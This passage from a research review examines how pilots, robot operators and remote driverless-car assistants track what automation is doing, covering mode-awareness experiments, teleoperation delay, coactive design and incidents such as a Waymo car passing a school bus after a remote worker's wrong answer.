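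Other incidents are harder to assign to one cause. In one, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. When the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots worked out the problem and started down, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its planned path and accelerated to its speed limit. Either a lesson on how the descent depends on the cruising altitude or a message that the descent would not start might have prevented this.

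Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for the 737-300 during fifteen simulator sessions. The crews soon mastered the basics, but in the later sessions they still had trouble with how the parts of the system worked together. They had learned "recipes" for standard tasks. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does in a normal takeoff but be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge.

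### A flight designed to expose gaps

Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots for their main experiment. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it. Each pilot flew a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. An observer recorded what the pilot did and asked questions when the workload was low.

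The researchers planned events to test three things. For routine skill, pilots changed the route, entered altitude restrictions and set up a holding pattern. For functional knowledge, they had to say, for example, how they would leave the automatic approach mode if air traffic control suddenly ordered a turn. For mode awareness, they predicted which labels would appear next, or said whether the aircraft would still level off after the instructor had pulled on the control column.

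Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks. More than 14 showed deficiencies on each of seven other tasks, though this count apparently includes anyone who got part of a task wrong.

| Task | Pilots who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 of 20 |
| Predict the two main mode labels during the takeoff roll | 5 of 20 |
| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 |
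| Name all three ways to leave the approach mode | 3 of 20 |
| Explain how the system controls speed in two types of VNAV descent | 9 of 20 for one type, 8 of 20 for the other |
| Say where each type of descent ends | 12 of 20 for one type, 9 of 20 for the other |
| Say what happens if the glideslope signal fails | 54 percent above 1,500 feet, 15 percent below |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. A pilot who can't recall that the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available at 2,000 feet may still use it well. But seven pilots knew no way to leave the approach mode, and seven more suggested at least one method that would not work. Six pilots, for instance, expected to cancel the mode by pressing its button again. With another aircraft in the way, a pilot whose first method failed might not have time to try another.

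The abandoned takeoff shows that pilots can fail at the same task in different ways. A pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle at this speed, for the reason given in the state-machine analysis. Of the 16 who did not, three realised their mistake when the observer asked directly about the autothrottle, so they had the knowledge but had not used it. One of the four who did disconnect it would still have stopped the aircraft, but thought that disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

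The glideslope failure points more towards the display. The glideslope is a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. When the simulated signal failed, a pointer and some guidance bars disappeared from the main flight display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The researchers did not time the delay precisely. Even so, removing symbols is a poor way to signal a fault.

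### Did experience help?

The two groups differed markedly on only three of the tasks that tested what they could do or explain.

| Task | Newcomers who had difficulty | Experienced pilots who had difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Use the programmed route to follow a radio bearing away from the airport | 6 of 6 | 7 of 14 |
| Say what the automation does if the pilot selects too steep a climb | 6 of 6 | 5 of 14 |
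| Program a descent to avoid traffic | 5 of 6 | 0 of 14 |

Newcomers were also more likely to enter a new target and then forget to switch on the mode that would use it. Five of the six did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. With only six newcomers, the study could have missed smaller benefits of experience on the other tasks.

Experience therefore helped with some of the work pilots do regularly, but it left large gaps in their knowledge of rare events. An ordinary flight seldom includes an abandoned takeoff or a failed glideslope. Pilots can also avoid the parts of the system they don't understand. For example, there are at least five ways to change altitude, and they can stick to the ones they know. As a result, they may never discover a mistaken belief, and one participant remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

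Sarter and Woods suspected that many experienced pilots were overconfident, because they did worse in the simulator than the researchers had expected from the questionnaire. This evidence is only suggestive, since different pilots answered the questionnaire and its question was much more general.

### Not looking, not being shown and not understanding

Newer automation did not solve the problem. In a full-mission simulator study of the Airbus A320, one of the most advanced airliners of its time, pilots still made mode errors and encountered automation surprises. They also had more opportunities to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. This may have been because the A320's systems were more autonomous and more closely linked.

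*What's it doing now* (Mumaw, 2000) described an experiment by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois that, unlike the study above and the 737 experiment, tracked pilots' eyes. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines flew a simulated hour-long trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles, then took a test of their mental model.

The flight included a late runway change, which deleted the takeoff speeds, and instructions from air traffic control that took the aircraft off its programmed path. At three points the experimenters artificially changed a mode label to see whether the pilot would notice. They also made the glideslope indication disappear.

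With these measurements, researchers can look for three different reasons why a pilot misses a mode change:

- A pilot who never glances at the label after the change was not looking.
- A pilot who looks, but finds the label missing or ambiguous, was not shown what was happening.
- A pilot who looks at a clear label and cannot say what it implies for the aircraft did not understand it.

Poor observability and gaps in the pilots' knowledge both contributed to automation surprises in the experiment. Pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. In other cases they looked at a label but did not work out its consequences.

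Watching the basic readings is sensible because they show whether the aircraft is where it should be. But the mode labels can reveal a problem before the aircraft leaves its intended path, when there is more time to correct it.

The three reasons are also hard to separate. Mumaw pointed out that knowledge guides monitoring, because pilots who don't expect a mode change have no reason to look for one. When eye tracking shows that pilots didn't look, the cause may therefore be that they didn't understand the automation. Looking at a display also doesn't prove that a pilot took anything in, as the missing glideslope pointer showed. Researchers need to combine eye tracking with asking pilots what the aircraft will do next.

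Sometimes the problem may be how two pilots divide the work. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of Boeing 737 crews and suggested that what investigators call "inadequate" monitoring may partly reflect both pilots checking the instruments at the same time. A crew could then miss something even if both pilots were attentive and well trained.

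### Opaque displays or recipe training?

Those who blame the display can point to labels that hide differences between modes. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, give an example from the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner. If air traffic control keeps the aircraft high for too long, the automation increases its speed to return quickly to the planned descent path. If the planned path is too steep, the automation holds the aircraft's speed until the path levels out. The display shows "PITCH" and "IDLE" in both cases, and only the target speed differs.

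A pilot could in principle work out which of the two was happening, but the software used 289 rules to choose its targets and control modes, and pilots received little or no training in them. Woods and Sarter doubted that minor changes to such labels would help much, and thought that telling pilots to watch the labels more closely was generally ineffective.

Those who blame training can point to gaps in airline courses. Mumaw, who worked at Boeing, argued that courses taught pilots how to operate the automation but not why it behaves as it does or when to use each mode. Pilots had to learn the rest on the job, without a teacher and with too little feedback from the system. He agreed that better displays were important but expected them to take longer to introduce, because most airliners that would be flying over the following years already existed or were of current designs. Airlines could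 change their courses much sooner. A manufacturer has an interest in remedies that do not require it to redesign its cockpits, but the point about timing is sound.

Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they relied on recipes more than anyone liked, because learning the systems took more time than was available. Competition made this worse, because an airline that found a better way to teach was under pressure to shorten the course instead of teaching pilots more.

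Sarter and Woods blame both the display and the training, and explain how each problem makes the other worse. When the display gives weak feedback, pilots have to use their mental models to work out what the automation is doing, and if those models are wrong, their conclusions will be too. Weak feedback also makes pilots less likely to notice and correct errors in their models, which would explain how a pilot can fly for 1,000 hours without discovering one.

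Automation surprises can have a mix of causes. Feary and colleagues summarise a study of 184 incident reports from 1990 to 1994, in which analysts attributed 46 percent of the surprises to data-entry mistakes, 34 percent to failures such as faulty hardware or database errors, 20 percent to missed mode changes, 18 percent to insufficient knowledge and 14 percent to poor coordination between the pilots. About 30 percent of the incidents fell into more than one category, so the total exceeds 100 percent. The share for insufficient knowledge is probably too low, because pilots can't report gaps they are unaware of.

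Woods and Sarter also recommend fewer modes, and fewer cases in which one mode changes into another by itself. This would leave less to display and teach. They admit this would be difficult, since airlines use different modes and manufacturers give different names to modes with the same purpose. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, doubt that designers can make the automation much simpler, because it has to fly in complex and changing conditions with little help from the pilot.

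### Can pilots explain a surprise afterwards?

Mauro and colleagues tested pilots' knowledge on its own by giving a written questionnaire to 202 airline pilots, 178 of whom returned usable responses. The questionnaire described events in which the automation had worked as designed but surprised the crew, and the pilots had to suggest causes. All the pilots received the takeoff event below, and each of the other events went to half of them.

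| Event | Gave only acceptable explanations | Gave none |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft overshoots the radio beam aligned with the runway after a sharp turn | 83% | 9% |
| The aircraft ignores a new heading just after takeoff | 48% | 32% |
| The aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot selects a lower altitude | 49% | 42% |
| The aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% | 58% |
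| The aircraft misses altitude restrictions during a VNAV descent | 21% | 61% |

The overshoot was easiest to explain because a pilot flying by hand can make the same mistake. The events just after takeoff and during the climb depend on rules that have no equivalent in manual flight. To explain the last two, pilots need to know how the computer stores and uses data that they mostly cannot see.

The pilots had no cockpit in front of them, so a missing or ambiguous label can't have caused these wrong answers directly, and the answers are good evidence of gaps in their knowledge. But the scores were lowest where the cockpit hides the most data, as we would also expect if poor feedback had stopped pilots from learning.

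Neither flight experience, experience with automation, nor the source of a pilot's training predicted the scores. This agrees with the 737 experiment and comes from a much larger sample. Fewer than 5 percent of the pilots thought they knew little about automation, so many were probably overconfident. However, the scoring counted blank answers as wrong, and some pilots may not have bothered to reply.

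Mauro and colleagues conclude that pilots should learn, for each mode, what the automation controls, which data it uses, what its targets are and what it does when it reaches or misses them, but don't need to know the engineering details. This knowledge is mostly functional, with enough about causes for a pilot to predict what the automation will do in an unfamiliar case. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro adds that such knowledge is only a framework, which a pilot has to fill with current information during the flight. He therefore treats poor mental models and poor information about the automation's state as separate problems that need different remedies.

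### A trial of a lesson and a new display

Feary and colleagues tested training and a new display on 27 MD-11 pilots in a simulator. One group flew with the normal display and no extra training. A second group first took a computer-based lesson, lasting about two hours, on the logic of vertical guidance. A third group took the same lesson and flew with the new display, which named the aircraft's behaviour. For example, it showed "LATE DESCENT" or "DESCENT OVERSPEED" instead of "PITCH" and "IDLE".

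The researchers stopped the simulator eight times. At each stop, pilots identified the aircraft's current targets and behaviour, then predicted those that would follow a given change. They also used sliding labels to show what the mode display would look like next.

| Score | No lesson, normal display | Lesson, normal display | Lesson, new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the present situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
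| Describing the next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Predicting the next mode display | 79% | 86% | 91% |

Pilots who had both the lesson and the new display were reliably better at describing the present situation and predicting the next mode display than pilots who had neither. The lesson alone brought no reliable improvement, though with so few pilots the trial could easily have missed one. The pilots with the new display were probably at a disadvantage because they had the least experience on the MD-11, an average of 604 hours, compared with 1,022 for the other trained group and 1,672 for the untrained group.

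However, the test favoured the new display in two ways, as Feary and colleagues acknowledge. First, to predict the next mode display, pilots using the new display had to choose one label for the aircraft's behaviour, while the others had to choose two control modes. This prediction task was the only measure on which the researchers reported a reliable advantage over the lesson alone. Second, the questions about the aircraft's behaviour used the same names as the new display, so pilots with the normal display had to translate.

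The trial also had no group with the new display but no lesson, so it could not test how the two remedies interact, which would affect how airlines and manufacturers spend their money. The lesson was associated with a gain of 5 points in describing the present situation, and the new display with a further 10. If pilots with only the display had scored about 75 percent, the two gains would simply add up. A score near 65 would suggest that pilots needed the lesson to make sense of the display, much as the fuller DURESS display mainly helped experts. A score near 80 would suggest that the display made the lesson unnecessary.

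Even a clear result would have applied to only part of the problem. The pilots kept the simulator fully automatic for as long as possible, so the trial did not cover the mixtures of programmed and manually selected modes that pilots find more troublesome. It also tested whether the pilots could answer questions while the simulator was stopped, not whether they would notice an unexpected mode change during a busy descent.

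### The same errors three decades later

US regulators and the aviation industry have continued to study the problem. AeroSafety World (2008) described a Flight Deck Automation Working Group, set up to make a broad assessment and recommend improvements. Regulators required changes to both training and displays for the 737 MAX's return to service after the MCAS accidents, so that case cannot show which remedy matters more.

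According to AIN's *VNAV Pilots' Friend or Foe* (2024), which draws on recent incident reports to NASA, the most common crew errors are the same as in the past. Pilots still find VNAV confusing, and US airspace now relies more heavily on procedures that use such systems. Because the reports are voluntary, they can show that the errors persist but not how often they occur. AIN calls for deep understanding and, above all, pilot discipline. The simulator studies give little support for putting discipline first, since pilots missed the glideslope failure even while looking straight at a display, and others did not know they had gaps in their knowledge.

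## How operators keep track of remote robots and vehicles

A pilot who loses track of the automation can still look out of the window and feel the aircraft bank, but the operator of a distant robot can do neither. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) divides such systems into a local site, with the operator and the controls, and a remote site, with the robot and its surroundings. During the job, almost everything the operator learns about the remote site arrives late over the link between the two, usually as pictures and a few readings. Operators therefore have to fill more gaps from their mental models and have fewer chances to discover that those models are wrong.

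### Moving and waiting

Suppose an operator on Earth moves a robot arm on the Moon at 10 centimetres a second, and signals take 1.5 seconds each way. When the operator sees the hand reach its target, the hand is already 15 centimetres past it, and it travels another 15 before the command to stop arrives. If the operator then steers it back by eye, it overshoots in the other direction, and it can keep swinging back and forth past the target.

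Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how delay affects the time people need for a simple task with a remote hand. People settled on a strategy of making a small move, stopping until they could see the result, and then making the next one. This "move-and-wait" strategy prevents the swinging, but each wait costs a full round trip. Ignoring reaction time, the total is roughly:

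time with delay = time without delay + (number of waits × round-trip delay)

A task that takes 20 seconds without delay, and in which the operator must wait six times, would take 38 seconds with a three-second round-trip delay. On Mars, with a 20-minute round trip, it would take about two hours. Later experiments at MIT found that delay did the most harm to the parts of a task that needed the most precision, which makes sense because people have to look more often when they position something exactly.

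Another solution is to let the machine do more by itself. In further MIT experiments, the operator started a series of short automatic programs at the remote site instead of guiding every movement. This had some advantages when the task was hard to control directly. The remote machine can correct its own movements without waiting for a signal to travel to the operator and back. But the operator has to supervise automation from a distance.

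### Steering a prediction

A predictive display lets the operator keep steering without waiting for the delayed picture to show each movement. A computer at the operator's end immediately applies each command to a model of the robot and draws the result over the picture, often as an outline. The operator steers the outline, and the real robot makes the same movements later.

To place the outline, the computer starts from the last position the robot reported and adds the movements whose results have not come back yet. If the latest picture shows the robot's hand at 40 centimetres, and the operator has since sent two commands to advance it by 5 centimetres, the outline appears at 50. Each new picture corrects the starting point, so errors do not build up.

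The prediction can still be wrong about anything that happened during the delay. Suppose a rover's wheels turn fast enough to move it 10 centimetres a second, but they slip in sand and it moves only 8. With a three-second round trip, a model that leaves out slipping puts the rover 6 centimetres too far forward. With a 20-minute round trip the error is 24 metres, and the operator could steer the rover into a rock that the outline has already passed.

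The motion of a free-floating object is easier to predict than the behavior of sand. In the German ROTEX experiment aboard the Space Shuttle in 1993, a computer on the ground guided a robot arm to catch a floating object despite a delay of several seconds. Contact is harder to predict, because a small error in the position of a handle can make the robot's hand knock it away instead of gripping it. Researchers have tried sending the remote robot short symbolic commands that it can check against what it encounters. If something goes wrong, the robot reports back, and the operator's simulation resets to match the real situation.

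A predictive display therefore has the same weakness as an estimated reading in a control room, because its outline looks equally solid whether the model is right or wrong. Drawing the uncertain part of the prediction as a widening blur would represent it more accurately, but would also make the robot harder to steer.

### A narrow view and no sense of balance

Even without delay, a camera is a poor substitute for being there. A person can see nearly everything to the front and sides without turning, while a robot's camera usually covers a fraction of that. Researchers call this narrow view the keyhole effect. The cameras on small rescue robots also sit near the floor, and from that height familiar objects look strange and operators find it hard to judge whether a gap is wide enough for the robot to pass.

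Operators also can't feel a remote robot tilt. A camera fixed to the robot tilts with it, so the floor can look level when the robot is on a steep slope. Wang, Lewis and Hughes (2004) noted that operators often rolled their robots over and sometimes did not realise it. In a simulation, they compared a separate tilt indicator with a camera view that the computer rotated to keep "down" at the bottom of the screen. People finished sooner and chose better paths with the rotated view. Both displays showed the tilt, but with the rotated view people did not have to combine the camera image with a separate indicator.

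Touch is harder to restore. D'Amore (2016) notes that operators often benefit greatly from feeling the forces on a remote hand, but that delay tends to make force-feedback systems unstable. The operator feels the contact late, pushes back against a force that has already changed, and can set the arm bouncing, so designers have to slow or soften the feedback, or show the force on a screen instead.

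### Where is the robot?

Burke, Murphy and colleagues (2004) observed a 16-hour disaster drill in which operators drove small search-and-rescue robots by remote control. They analysed what the operators said and found that the operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than driving. The operators had trouble relating the robot's view to their understanding of the site, and compensated by talking to team members who were there.

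Yanco and Drury (2004) studied experienced rescuers driving a robot through a test course. On average, the rescuers spent about 30 percent of each run solely trying to work out where the robot was and what was around it. Not all of that time was wasted, because looking around is also part of searching, but it is a large share when minutes matter.

Operators can also misinterpret a clear, accurate picture if they are wrong about where the camera is pointing. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, Drury, Scholtz and Yanco saw an operator turn the camera to one side, forget having done so, and drive on as if it pointed ahead. An arrow showing the camera's direction would have helped, provided it was somewhere the operator looked while driving.

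From three real disasters and nine exercises, Murphy and Burke (2005) concluded that operators' limited awareness of the situation held back performance more than the robot's lack of autonomy did. They reported that two operators working together were nine times as likely to find a victim as one working alone. That figure should be treated with some caution because conditions in field exercises are hard to control. A large benefit is still plausible, since one person can drive while the other keeps track of where the robot has been.

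### From missing context to missing reasons

Operators of a more autonomous robot don't have to drive it, so they don't have to know where every wheel is, but a study of a desert rover suggests that autonomy partly replaces this problem with another. The rover, Zoë, searched for signs of life in Chile's Atacama Desert while scientists in Pittsburgh sent it instructions and studied what it found. Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2006), in *Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration*, report that the scientists made errors both in commanding the rover and in interpreting its data.

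In a 2007 article, the same three researchers compared different levels of rover autonomy over two years of the project. When the rover had little autonomy, the scientists' main difficulty was not knowing what its surroundings were like or what had happened there. When it made more decisions by itself, they had more trouble working out why it had done something. A missing photograph, for example, might mean that the camera had failed, that the rover had run out of time, or that its software had classified the target as uninteresting. The scientists would need to know which had happened to decide whether to send the instruction again.

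This was an observational study, and other things besides autonomy changed between the two years. For instance, the scientists gained experience, so they may have needed less help with context. The finding therefore doesn't establish that autonomy alone caused the shift, but it fits Woods and Sarter's argument that automation becomes harder to follow when it acts without an instruction immediately beforehand.

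In a later experiment, reported in *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh (2008) tested a software stand-in that commented on people's plans before the robot carried them out. People using it did better on an exploration task, worked more efficiently and had more accurate mental models of what the robot could do. They also reported feeling more effective, though self-reports are weaker evidence. The stand-in works like a predictive display, but for decisions instead of movements, and both can warn only of problems that their model of the robot includes.

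A human colleague might have noticed that the scientists were confused, but the rover had no way to tell. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives a household robot a limited version of this ability. The robot keeps one map of where objects are and another of where a person probably thinks they are. It updates the second map only with objects the person could have seen while walking around. It can then mention just the objects that the person needs and is wrong about. Software for remote work would have the advantage of a record of every picture it sent, but it would still have to guess what the operator noticed.

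### Working out who needs to see what

An operator can't read everything a robot measures, and the link may not carry it all, so designers have to choose what to show. Coactive design is a method for making that choice. Matthew Johnson and colleagues set it out in a 2014 article, building on the idea of automation as a team member. They start from interdependence, the ways people and robots rely on each other to get a job done, and use it to derive requirements for observability, predictability and directability. All three apply in both directions, so the robot may also need to observe and influence what the operator does. Predictability means that each party can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.

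The designer divides the job into small steps and lists the abilities each step needs. For every ability, a colour-coded analysis table records how well each party could do the step and whether the other could help. For the party doing the work, green means it can do the step alone, yellow that it can but not reliably, orange that it needs help, and red that it cannot do it. A second set of colours records whether the other party's help would improve efficiency, would improve reliability or is essential, or whether the other party cannot help.

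One row of such a table, for a robot that has to turn a valve, might read as follows:

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Find the valve's position and the direction it faces |
| Robot does the step | Orange: it can measure shapes but cannot reliably pick out the valve |
| Operator helps | Orange: the help is essential |
| Observability | The operator sees the robot's measurements in three dimensions, with its estimate of the valve drawn over them |
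| Predictability | The operator sees a preview of how the arm will reach for that estimate |
| Directability | The operator can drag the drawn valve to the right place before the arm moves |

The last three entries specify the display. If the robot can later find valves reliably, its entry turns green and the operator may need only the preview. The designer also fills in the opposite arrangement, in which the operator does the step and the robot helps, so the team has an alternative if the first arrangement fails.

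*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, regulations and research papers into six broad categories, such as information sharing and control. The list can help a designer notice that a specification has left out a whole category of requirements. The coactive table is better for deciding which reading a particular operator needs during a particular step, but it depends on the designer's estimate of what the robot can do. If the designer marks a robot green but it fails one time in 50, the display may hide the failure.

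### Coactive design in a robot contest

Johnson's team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), used the method in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, the US defence research agency's contest for disaster-response robots. IHMC won the simulated round in 2013 and came second in the trials with real robots that December. In the 2015 finals, 23 teams attempted eight tasks, including driving a car, turning a valve and climbing stairs. IHMC came second again, and its robot completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about six minutes slower than the winning robot from the South Korean institute KAIST.

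The organisers restricted communication to imitate a disaster. While a robot was indoors at the finals, its operators had a constant link of 9,600 bits a second and a much faster one that cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time. A 12-kilobyte picture would take 10 seconds to send over the slow link. Teams therefore had to choose carefully what to send, which suited a method designed to identify what operators need.

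Several teams used the same model of robot as IHMC, the Atlas, and IHMC finished ahead of them in both the trials and the finals. Better hardware therefore can't explain that part of its success, but better software for walking and balance might. IHMC's robot fell during its first run in the finals, and KAIST won with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels. IHMC's results show that a team can use coactive design to build a very good system under pressure, but not how many of the team's points came from the method. To measure that, researchers would have to give similar operators the same robot with displays designed in different ways.

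### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless cars have made remote supervision an everyday job. A remote worker may connect from another state or country without having followed the trip, and can't feel the car brake as a driver inside it would. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how these workers help their vehicles. The companies described "remote assistance", in which a person gives information or advice while the vehicle continues to drive itself.

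Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the remote operator's job at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to that of a dispatcher advising a human driver. At Waymo, which had more than 3,000 cars, about 70 workers were on duty worldwide at any time. They don't watch particular cars. When a car sends a question, an available worker answers it, usually within seconds, and then returns to a pool to wait for a question from another car.

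Like Bainbridge's operators who take over after an alarm, a remote worker has had no time to get a feel for the situation and has only seconds to respond. The job may also be getting less routine. According to Motional's letter, unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 percent by 2026, after its cars got better at avoiding them. The remaining requests are probably more varied, and so harder to practise for.

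Companies show remote workers different information. Zoox shows what the car sees and hears and what it plans to do, which covers both observability and predictability. Motional's cars send a description of the situation and a proposed plan, and workers can use the exterior cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. The table lists what workers may do, according to the letters, and the one-way delays reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

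| Company | What the remote worker may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposal or suggest another | 100–140 milliseconds, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | 300 milliseconds to the worker, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
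| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short way and, as a last resort, drive it | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 milliseconds within the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | At worst 333 milliseconds |

Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 miles per hour off a fast road, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. All seven companies refused to disclose how often workers intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how often the workers' advice is wrong.

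Markey's office criticises the lack of any federal limit on delay. That criticism is strong for remote driving, but when a stationary car needs a question answered, a quarter of a second matters much less than whether the worker understands the scene. The companies also say that their vehicles will stop safely if no answer comes. Markey's office replies that this assumes the vehicle can always reach a safe place without help. The companies say their vehicles will reject unsafe advice too, but an incident in Texas casts doubt on that claim.

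### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms, but nobody was hurt.

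The car was behaving correctly until a person advised it. In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't explain why the worker answered as they did. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection was to blame, but the car was standing still, so pictures a fraction of a second old would probably have shown the same lights and arms. The worker may have had a poor view or looked too briefly. Four other vehicles drove past the bus before the worker replied, which may also have suggested that the bus's signals were off.

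The car's own check might have missed the mistake because it depends on what the car can detect. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But if it requests help with the signals because it can't classify them confidently, it has little basis for overruling the answer. The check is therefore weakest on the questions where the car most needs help.

A row in a coactive table could have exposed this dependence. For observability, the worker would need to see the stop arms and several flashes of the lights. For predictability, the worker would need to know that "No" will send the car past the bus, since the question sounds like a request for a label but the answer gives the car permission to go. For directability, the worker would need a way to say "I can't tell, so stay there". Waiting would have delayed the empty car by perhaps a minute.

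Remote advice was only part of a wider problem with school buses. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software. On 6 November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked. According to The Machine Record, an online case registry, NHTSA found that most of the known incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the update was fully deployed. This finding covers all reported incidents, including those that didn't involve a remote worker.

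Waymo is relying on remote workers in more situations. Its 2026 recall over freeway construction zones, filed with NHTSA, includes better recognition of these zones and more capability for remote assistance if a car enters one. This is a sensible backup, but the worker may have to understand an unfamiliar scene while freeway traffic approaches at high speed.

### When the remote worker drives

Tesla allows its remote workers to take the controls in rare cases. According to its March 2026 letter, they can do so only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Three crashes that happened while a remote worker was driving have become public.

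In the first crash, in Austin in July 2025, the car had stopped on the right side of a street and did not continue, so the safety monitor on board asked for help. Electrek (2026), citing Tesla's report to NHTSA, writes that the remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another safety monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. According to the crash report filed with NHTSA, the remote driver took over while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. Tesla also told NHTSA that a remote operator was driving in a third crash, in Houston.

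Both Austin crashes happened below the 10-mile-per-hour limit, and the low speed probably kept the harm small. Delay could have contributed to the crashes. With a round-trip delay of 0.4 seconds, a car at 10 miles per hour travels about 1.8 metres between something appearing in front of the camera and the brakes responding, even if the remote driver reacts instantly. Tesla has not disclosed its actual delay. The driver might also have had a poor view of the fence, or misjudged the car's position as the rescue-robot operators did. The safety monitor was in the car with a direct view, so an obvious precaution would be to have that person talk the remote driver through the manoeuvre or do it instead.

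The published crash narratives describe what the car did but not what the remote driver could see, so readers can't tell whether the driver had a bad view, a delayed view, or a wrong belief about the situation. Companies already have some of the missing evidence. Tesla logs every remote action, and May Mobility records its remote workers' screens. If crash reports had to include the picture on the worker's screen and the time of each command, investigators could compare what the worker was shown with what the worker did.

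## Is it enough to know when a system fails without knowing why?

An investigator has to find out why a remote driver hit a fence, but a supervisor may not need to know why a system fails. A supervisor who knew exactly which cases the system gets wrong could take over those cases and leave the rest alone, whatever caused the errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a system handles correctly and the cases it gets wrong its error boundary. They separate the question "When does the AI err?" from the question of how it works, and argue that good teamwork depends heavily on the first. Knowing the error boundary is a form of functional knowledge, and knowing the reasons for it is causal knowledge.

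### What the boundary is worth

Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a person gets 80 percent right on any case they take over. The person is less accurate than the system but can still improve the result by taking over the cases the system is likely to get wrong.

| Cases the person takes over | System gets right | Person gets right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | – | 90 |
| Exactly the 10 failures | 90 | 8 | 98 |
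| 20 cases, including all 10 failures | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| 10 cases, 5 of them failures | 85 | 8 | 93 |
| 10 cases at random | 81 | 8 | 89 |
| All 100 | – | 80 | 80 |

If the person takes over n cases and k of them are failures, the expected number of correct cases is 90 + k − 0.2n. Taking over a case therefore raises the expected total whenever the system's chance of failing on it is above 20 percent, the person's own error rate. The formula doesn't include the reason for the failure, which is the best argument for the view that a supervisor needs to know only when the system fails.

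The argument assumes that the person has time to take over and does as well on the cases the system fails as on other cases. If those cases are hard for people too, and the person gets only half of them right, the best possible total drops from 98 to 95. The argument also assumes that the person already knows when the system fails. Most of the evidence is about how people learn this and whether they then act on it.

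### Telling drivers about the limits

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a set distance from the car in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so drivers need to know when to step in. *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) examines how the information drivers first receive about the system affects what they later believe about it. A doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the simulator experiment.

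The 51 drivers were in three groups, each of which read a different description of the system. One description was correct, one left out problems the drivers would meet, and one added problems that never occurred. All the drivers then drove the same 56 kilometres of highway three times within six weeks, using identical cruise control and working on a visual task as they drove. The thesis treats working more slowly on this task as a sign that the driver expected trouble.

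Correctly informed drivers worked less on the side task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers with the incomplete description did so only after a problem had surprised them once. Their trust fell steadily over the three drives, while trust grew in the correctly informed group, although the cruise control failed equally often for both. Telling people where a system fails can therefore spare them from finding out by surprise, without necessarily discouraging them from using it.

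Drivers forgot limits they didn't encounter. The group that had read about imaginary problems was already less watchful for them by the second drive. This was harmless because the problems weren't real, but the thesis found the same tendency with real limits. Fifteen people read the owner's manual and then drove a real car on the same route ten times in two months, and the limits they never encountered tended to fade from their mental models. Drivers are therefore most likely to forget the rarest failures, which they know about only from being told. The thesis recommends periodic reminders on the car's display.

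### A boundary that moves

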